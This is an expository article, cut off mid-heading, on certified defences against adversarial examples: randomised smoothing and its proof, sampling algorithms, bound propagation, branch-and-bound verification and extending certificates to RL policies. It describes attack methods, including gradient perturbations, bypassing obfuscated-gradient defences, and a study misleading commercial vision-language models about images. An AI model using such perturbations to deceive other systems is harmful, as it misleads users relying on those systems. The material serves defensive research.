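# Certified defences and randomised smoothing, and how far their guarantees carry over to control policies

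## What a robustness certificate is, for a classifier and for a policy

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a machine-learning model's input, up to a stated size, will change its output. Researchers first developed certificates for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the kinds of object in a photograph. Randomised smoothing, the form that scales to large image classifiers, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most frequent output. Around 2019, researchers began to extend certificates to policies, which choose a sequence of actions, for example to steer a robot or play a video game. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so some of the reasoning behind certificates for classifiers no longer holds.

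### Adversarial examples

The demand for certificates grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. A pattern too faint for a person to notice, added to a photograph of a panda, made the image classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

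Such a pattern is easy to find. Training a classifier already requires a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing each number in the image makes the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every number by 0.007 in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker shifts each input by ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, it rises by 10.5, although no single input has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its effects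 on different inputs mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the disturbance.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for a model f and an original input x if the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε and f(x′) differs from f(x). Applying this definition requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, how to measure distance, and how large ε may be. A guarantee covers only attacks within its threat model. For example, a guarantee about faint changes across a whole image does not cover stickers on a stop sign, which can mislead a classifier while leaving the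 sign readable to a driver.

People who test defences usually also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. For a classifier, a certificate makes this distinction unnecessary because it guarantees that no disturbance of the permitted size will change the prediction, whatever the attacker knows.

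### Measuring the size of a disturbance

Most threat models measure a disturbance with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into a single number. Three norms are common, and two small disturbances to a four-number input show how they differ.

| Norm | How to compute it | Change of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | Change of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Add the sizes of all the changes, ignoring signs | 0.7 | 1.0 |
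| ℓ2 | Square each change, add the squares, take the square root | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest single change, ignoring signs | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and by that measure the two disturbances are equally large. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 could use only the evenly spread one, while an attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 0.8 could use only the concentrated one.

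The norms differ much more on images, and a radius means little without its norm and the scale of the inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by one brightness level out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5 and an ℓ1 norm of about 590. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

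### From failed attacks to proofs

Most early defences were empirical. Their designers modified a model or its training, ran known attacks against it, and reported that the attacks failed. As Cohen and colleagues point out, such a test shows only that those specific attacks failed.

Later attacks often succeeded against uncertified defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they spoiled the gradient that attacks follow but did not remove the adversarial examples. For instance, a defence can pass each image through a clean-up step that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged,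 and this approximation is accurate enough to guide the attack. With this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, within the threat models that the designers had chosen.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence. Because an attacker needs only one disturbance that works, a defender has to show that none exists, and no number of failed attacks can show that.

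The vulnerability has persisted as models have improved. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used attack techniques roughly ten years old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 about the content of images. They computed the disturbances on publicly available image models, without access to the weights of the commercial models.

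A certificate replaces the search for attacks with an argument that covers every disturbance in the threat model at once. The methods for producing one differ in how much they can settle:

- An exact method decides, for a given input and radius, whether any disturbance within that radius changes the output.
- A conservative method either proves that no such disturbance exists or declines to answer, and it may decline even when none exists.
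- A probabilistic method estimates what it needs from random samples, so its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

The certified radius of an input is the size of disturbance up to which a method guarantees that the output stays the same. It can be much smaller than the smallest disturbance that changes the output. If that disturbance has size 1.0, an exact method will certify a radius of 0.9, while a conservative one might certify no more than 0.6.

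A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays constant near a given input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a critical assessment of certified defences, that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class, and that the class it protects may be wrong.

### Policies and the pole on the cart

A standard test problem illustrates the terms used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a version in which a pole stands on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The joint between them has no motor, so the only way to keep the pole upright is to push the cart left or right.

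The state is the complete description of the situation at one moment. An observation is the information the policy receives about the state, which may be incomplete. For the cart, the observation is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, here a push left or right. The environment (the simulated cart, pole and track) then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores the step.

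The cart's policy earns a reward of 1 at every step. Each run, called an episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches 500 steps. The return is the total reward over an episode, so a policy that balances the pole throughout earns a return of 500. Some tasks give later rewards less weight in the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1.

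OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, notes that a policy choosing from a short list of actions closely resembles a classifier. The policy takes an observation instead of an image and outputs an action instead of a label. Policies are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* prints a sample opening observation in which a pole balanced on a cart leans by 0.023 radians, a little over one degree. Suppose a policy always pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans. An attacker who can change each observed number by up to 0.03 can make the pole appear to lean 0.007 radians the other way, and the policy will then push in the wrong direction.

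### What makes a policy harder to certify

A robustness certificate for a policy resembles one for a classifier when it covers a single decision. Over an episode, each action changes what the policy observes next, and the attacker can adapt between steps.

A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, but a policy's wrong push changes the cart's speed and the pole's tilt, so later observations differ from those of an undisturbed episode even if the attacker does nothing more. *Reward-Preserving Attacks*, a paper on training policies under attack, describes disturbances in reinforcement learning as compounding along trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces. Guarantees for the observations of an undisturbed episode may be of no use once one wrong action has led to different observations.

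An attacker can choose each disturbance after seeing the episode's earlier observations, noise and actions. Such an attacker is called an adaptive adversary. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) illustrates this with the video game Pong. The policy's moves matter most when the ball is approaching the paddle, so an attacker with a limited budget does best to save it for those moments. Someone attacking the cart could likewise wait until the pole was close to tipping. Proofs that treat the disturbance as fixed in advance do not automatically cover adaptive adversaries.

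A per-step certificate for a policy guarantees that the action at one time step does not change. A return certificate gives a lower bound on the return, or on the probability of reaching a given return, even if individual actions change.

The threat model must also specify the period that the attacker's budget covers. A per-step budget limits the disturbance at each time step, and an episode budget limits it over the whole episode. Under the ℓ2 norm, disturbances of size 0.1 at each of 500 steps have a total size of about 2.24, the square root of 500 × 0.1². With only an episode budget of 2.24, the attacker may put all of it into one step.

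Most work on policies assumes that the attacker alters the policy's observations but not the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise this assumption in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the policy a substitute ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. Their example is a car with a faulty position reading, which plans its route from the wrong location and may hit a wall.

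This assumption is still common. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that most existing attacks disturb the observation, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) derives its guarantees in the same setting. A heavier pole, a push on the cart or an opponent in the same game changes what actually happens, so it requires a different threat model.

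### The function Φ and its inverse

Smoothing certificates for classifiers and for policies both use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, so their formulas contain the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at or below z. Half of all draws fall below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* gives Φ(1) as about 0.841, and by symmetry Φ(−1) is about 0.159. For noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability that a draw is below t is Φ(t/σ).

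The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.282, 0.99 to 2.326 and 0.999 to 3.090. Probabilities below 0.5 map to negative numbers. The values grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, but slowly. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the result by only about 2.4.

Φ⁻¹ also gives the distance the bell curve must shift for a probability to drop to one half. For example, 90% of draws from the standard curve fall below 1.282, but if the curve shifts to the right by 1.282, only half do. Randomised smoothing uses Φ⁻¹ in this way to convert the share of noisy copies that receive the same answer into a certified radius.

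## How Gaussian smoothing certifies a classifier

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when every coordinate of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε is the noise.

The noise is much larger than the disturbances the method certifies against. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while typical certified radii are around 1. Moving the image a short distance therefore barely changes the collection of noisy copies that f classifies. At σ = 0.5, moving the image by 0.1 cannot change any class's share of the noisy copies by more than 8 percentage points, whatever f is, so a class with a clear lead stays ahead.

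### The smoothing theorem

Suppose f returns class A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and the runner-up class on a share pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every disturbance whose ℓ2 norm is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.282), or about 0.53. If there are only two classes, pB = 1 − pA, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

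The theorem holds for any classifier f, including a neural network of any size or design. It also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, which matters in practice because nobody can compute the exact shares for a neural network. The radius is proportional to σ if the shares stay the same, but heavier noise usually makes f less accurate and so lowers pA.

### Proof for two classes

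Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, where pA is greater than one half. These copies form a bell-shaped cloud centred on x. When an attacker adds a disturbance δ to x, the centre of the cloud moves to x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the new cloud.

All that is known about f is that it returns A on a share pA of the old cloud. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A on the smallest share of the new cloud, of all classifiers that return A on a share pA of the old one.

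To find it, compare how densely each cloud covers a given point z. The density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the disturbance, and the dot product δ·(z − x) depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The new cloud has more points on the side towards which the attacker moved the image and fewer on the opposite side. The worst classifier returns A where the ratio is lowest. Those points form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here is at right angles to δ.

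An exchange argument shows that no other classifier does worse than the half-space. Let t be the ratio at the boundary, and take any other classifier that also returns A on a share pA of the old cloud. The ratio is at most t at points where only the half-space returns A, and above t at points where only the other classifier does. These two sets of points have equal weight in the old cloud, so the second set weighs at least as much as the first in the new cloud. The other classifier's share of A on the new cloud is therefore at least as large as the half-space's.

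This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 as a result about statistical tests. The tests decide which of two known distributions, "old" or "new", produced a sample. To detect the new distribution as often as possible while keeping the probability of wrongly choosing "new" within a given limit, a test should choose "new" wherever the ratio of the new density to the old exceeds a threshold. In smoothing, returning B corresponds to choosing "new". The base classifier returns B on only 1 − pA of the old cloud, and the lemma gives the classifier that, within this limit, returns B on as much of the new cloud as possible.

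It remains to calculate the half-space's share. Along the direction of δ, the old cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The half-space contains a share pA of it, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The centre of the new cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This lower bound exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. After a disturbance of size 0.3, the classifier still assigns at least 75% of the noisy copies to A. A disturbance of size 0.64 could reduce that share to half.

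With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how much a competing class's share can grow. In the worst case, that class's points form a half-space on the side the attacker moves toward, and its share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

### In what sense the radius is tight

The half-spaces in the proof are possible base classifiers. For any disturbance longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed prediction changes. A method that uses only pA and pB therefore cannot certify any such disturbance. Cohen and colleagues also show that, for a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and R equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

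For other base classifiers, R can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 receive A, so the certified radius there is only about 0.1. But at most 46% of the noisy copies of any input can fall in the B interval, so the smoothed classifier always returns A and no disturbance can change its prediction.

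Certifying a radius larger than R requires more information about f. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a certified radius that also uses local Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function's output can change near a given input.

### The Lipschitz version

The smoothing theorem can itself be stated as a limit on a rate of change. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any function h with values between 0 and 1. If ĥ(x) is the average of h over the noisy copies of x, then moving x by a distance ‖δ‖ changes Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. That is, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

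To derive the certified radius R, let h be 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ(x) = pA. A disturbance δ can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The runner-up class B can therefore become as probable as A only if 2‖δ‖/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which rearranges to ‖δ‖ ≥ R.

Applying Φ⁻¹ is essential to the strength of this result. Salman and colleagues also bound how fast the probability ĥ itself can change, but that simpler bound never certifies a radius above about 0.63σ, even when every noisy copy receives class A. The Lipschitz version is also more general than the original theorem, because h can be any score between 0 and 1 and need not stand for a class.

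### Earlier and looser bounds

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first certificate of this kind. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that the result reveals little about any single record. It guarantees that if an outcome has probability p, a slight change to the database cannot raise that probability above e^β × p + γ, where β and γ are small numbers that depend on the noise. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

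Under a disturbance that the guarantee covers, pA can then fall no lower than (pA − γ)/e^β, and pB can rise no higher than e^β × pB + γ. Class A is certain to keep its lead if

pA > e^(2β) × pB + (1 + e^β) × γ.

The method was the first to produce certificates for a large classifier on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small noise-adding network, placed it in front of the existing classifier Inception-v3, and certified 60% of test images as correctly classified under any disturbance with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.1. Accuracy on undisturbed images fell from 77.5% to 69%.

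*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained a larger radius using Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between the Gaussian distributions centred on x and x + δ has a simple formula, and passing both distributions through a classifier cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that could make a different class the most probable. If the divergence between the two Gaussians is smaller than that, the prediction cannot change.

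Both bounds are considerably looser than the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma because they reduce the difference between the two clouds to one or two numbers, while the lemma uses the density ratio at every point. The table gives the radius from each formula for σ = 1 and two classes.

| Bound | pA = 0.8 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, differential privacy | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues, Rényi divergence | 0.67 | 1.91 |
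| Cohen and colleagues, Neyman–Pearson | 0.84 | 2.33 |

### Predicting with a finite number of noisy copies

The theorem concerns exact probabilities, but a program can only draw a finite number of noisy copies of the input and count the classes that f returns as votes. Cohen and colleagues give one algorithm for predicting a class and another, which takes more computation, for certifying a radius.

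The prediction algorithm draws n noisy copies of the input and compares the vote counts of the two leading classes. It then calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, a failure probability that the user chooses, the algorithm returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. For example, with α = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, it returns a prediction if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

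On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the algorithm abstained on 12% of test images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have misclassified anyway. Using so few copies lowered accuracy only from 69% to 65%.

An attacker can make abstention much more common. A disturbance slightly smaller than R may leave class A with only just over half of the noisy copies, and a sample of votes will then be too evenly split for the prediction algorithm to choose a class. The certificate does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the exact smoothed classifier still returns A.

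### Certifying a radius

The certification algorithm needs a candidate class and a reliable lower bound on that class's probability. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger number of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α.
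4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies to avoid bias. A class that leads in the first sample may lead partly by chance, so counting those votes again would tend to overestimate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because a class that is not the most probable will rarely receive enough votes in the second sample to pass the test in the last step.

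The algorithm uses 1 − pA as an upper bound on pB instead of estimating pB separately, since the runner-up could receive at most all the votes that the candidate does not. This makes the certified radius smaller than it could be when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, but Cohen and colleagues found that they usually go to a single runner-up.

The lower bound comes from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the candidate receives k votes out of n, the bound is the value of pA at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. Any smaller pA would make that chance less than α. When all n votes agree, the chance is pAⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). Ten unanimous votes at α = 0.001 give a bound of 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.501, which is barely enough to certify anything. Nine unanimous votes would not be enough. For other counts, software computes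 the bound as the α-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

This procedure is still standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two rounds of sampling and the same bound to perceptual hashes, short codes that help computers recognise altered copies of an image.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and the classifier assigns the candidate class to 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14. If the true probability were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the observed share would be the same, but the bound would drop to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99.

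### What the confidence level covers

The failure probability α refers only to the random noise that the certification algorithm draws. For any given input, the algorithm has at most probability α of returning a radius within which the smoothed prediction can change. A correct certificate covers every disturbance within the radius with certainty.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so when many inputs are certified, some of the certificates may be wrong. With α = 0.001 and 500 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. The reported share of images that are correctly classified and certified is therefore an estimate of the certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns this estimate into a lower bound. For a reported 49% on 500 images, the bound is 48% with 99.9% confidence.

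A user also cannot rerun the algorithm until it returns a satisfactory radius, because each attempt has its own chance of error and these chances add up.

### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. They trained their base classifier, a widely used image network called ResNet-50, on noisy images so that it would cope with the noise. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images. The table shows the best certified accuracy at four radii, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is the same smoothed classifier's accuracy on undisturbed images.

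| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The main table of the original paper lists σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0, which appears to be a mistake. The full results in the appendix show a certified accuracy at that radius of zero for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.50 cannot certify a radius above about 1.9, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label.

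No single classifier achieves all four of these figures. The one with σ = 1.00 certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0, but only 38% at radius 0.5, where the classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies 49%. Its clean accuracy is also 23 percentage points lower than that of the σ = 0.25 classifier. Better training has since improved these results.

### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), because the base classifier had to run about 100,000 times. Predicting a label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test set at this rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

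Many inputs do not need so many samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the certified radius and accuracy fall with fewer samples, and extends smoothing to models that process both images and text. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) chooses a sample size for each input, which made certification on ImageNet more than four times faster but reduced the certified radius by 0.10.

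Larger savings are possible when the user only wants to know whether an input is certifiable at one particular radius, that is, whether pA exceeds a threshold. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, the threshold is Φ(1), or about 0.841. If only half of the first few hundred noisy copies receive the candidate class, there is no need to draw another 99,000.

Recalculating an ordinary confidence bound after every vote to decide whether to stop early creates many chances for error. To account for this, *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) samples in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies and divides α among the stages. The procedure needed up to 42 times fewer samples for ensembles of ImageNet classifiers.

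Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals computed one after each sample, with confidence 1 − α that all of them contain the true probability. The user can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop as soon as it settles the question.

One way to build such a sequence is to update the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on samples, and to allow the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling continues. Another way uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of pA, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the odds are fair, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most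 α. At α = 0.001, the method therefore rules out any value of pA for which the gambler reaches 1,000 units.

Voráček compared the betting method with the staged procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The figures are the average number of samples each method needed to decide whether an image was certifiable at a given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Staged procedure | Betting method |
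|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the standard bound is usually more conservative than α requires. Adding a random draw to the calculation removes this excess and increases the certified radius, most of all when pA is close to 1.

Some recent methods certify new inputs without drawing noisy copies of them. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the original image. These predictions are not bounds, so a surrogate that overestimates pA would produce a false certificate. To guard against this, Park and colleagues run the full sampling procedure on separate calibration inputs, measure how far the surrogate overestimates, and subtract a margin large enough to cover nearly all of those errors.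 Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on their image benchmarks, and the computation saved exceeded that spent preparing the surrogate after roughly 100,000 inputs.

But the margin changes what the guarantee means. In the original algorithm, α limits the chance of error on each input, whereas Park and colleagues' guarantee is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose inputs could look for those on which the surrogate overestimates most.

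In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the input by a linear function, so that they can calculate the effect of Gaussian noise with a formula. This gives an approximate distribution of class probabilities, and drawing samples from it takes far less computation than running the network again. The method was up to 494 times faster than standard smoothing on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. Their Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the randomness of these samples but not for any error in the linear approximation, so the certified radius is only as reliable as that approximation.

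## Certificates computed from the network itself

Randomised smoothing needs only the base classifier's answers. Other methods use the network's weights to calculate how much its outputs can change when the input changes. They draw no random samples, so their certificates hold with certainty rather than with a stated confidence.

### Interval bound propagation

Bound propagation passes a set of inputs through a network and computes guaranteed ranges for the outputs. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, takes the network's weights, an input and an ℓ∞ radius ε. It replaces each number in the input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer.

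A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. If the input ranges have midpoints m and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its negative entries made positive. Many networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The method applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

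Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one score:

h1 = relu(x1 − x2), h2 = relu(x1 + x2), score = h2 − 2h1 − 0.5.

The classifier returns class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5. Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
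| x1 + x2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| h2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The lower bound on the score is negative, so the method cannot certify the input. But the true minimum is +0.1, at (0.6, 0.4), so no permitted disturbance changes the class.

The bound of −0.1 combines h1 = 0.2 with h2 = 0.8, but no input produces both. The value of h1 reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), where h2 is 1.0, and h2 falls to 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4), where h1 is 0. Interval bound propagation stores a separate range for each neuron without tracking that both depend on the same inputs, so it has to allow for impossible combinations. The resulting error grows as it passes through more layers.

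### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds the score with a linear function of the inputs, which preserves much of the relationships between neurons. The CROWN family of methods takes the same weights, input and radius, and works backwards from the score through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from above or below.

Suppose the input to a ReLU, z, lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and needs no approximation. If the range includes zero, the ReLU bends, so the method bounds it with two straight lines. The upper bound is the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve. The lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. To bound the score from below, the method uses the upper line for neurons that reduce the score and a lower line for neurons that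 increase it.

In the example, x1 + x2 is always positive, so h2 equals x1 + x2. The range of x1 − x2 includes zero, and the upper line gives h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1. Substituting both into the score gives

score ≥ (x1 + x2) − 2 × (0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1) − 0.5 = 2x2 − 0.7.

The smallest permitted x2 is 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1. This is the true minimum, and the input is certified.

The method is not always exact, because a straight line cannot match the bend. When x1 = x2, the upper line allows h1 to be 0.1, although its true value is 0. If the score is h2 − h1 − 0.75 instead, this error makes certification fail, because the same substitution gives a lower bound of −0.05 when the true minimum is 0.05.

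### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the bend by splitting the problem into cases. Take the score h2 − h1 − 0.75 again:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 is 0 and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 is x1 − x2 and the score is 2x2 − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

The score is positive in both cases, so the input is certified.

In a larger network, the verifier splits one neuron at a time and computes linear bounds for each case. It sets aside the cases it can prove and splits the others again. The bounds stay loose only at the neurons it has not yet split. Given enough time, it either proves that the output cannot change or finds a disturbance that changes it, which makes it a complete verifier.

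The number of cases can double with every split, so splitting 30 neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*), and no known method is fast on every network.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven current tools performed on shared tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It adjusts the lines used in the relaxation to tighten the bounds, and includes the conditions from each split when calculating them. In the main track it settled 2,575 tasks, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

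The competition's tasks also indicate the size of network that researchers now try to verify:

- ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs per network. Some of the original proofs took days, while the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.
- The image classifiers in the main track had at most 7.4 million parameters. Those for two standard image collections had 2.5 to 3.8 million, and tools had 100 seconds per image.
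- Two sets of tasks included networks with 67 or 68 million parameters, but no more than five inputs could vary.
- The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. It was in a secondary track, and some of its tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

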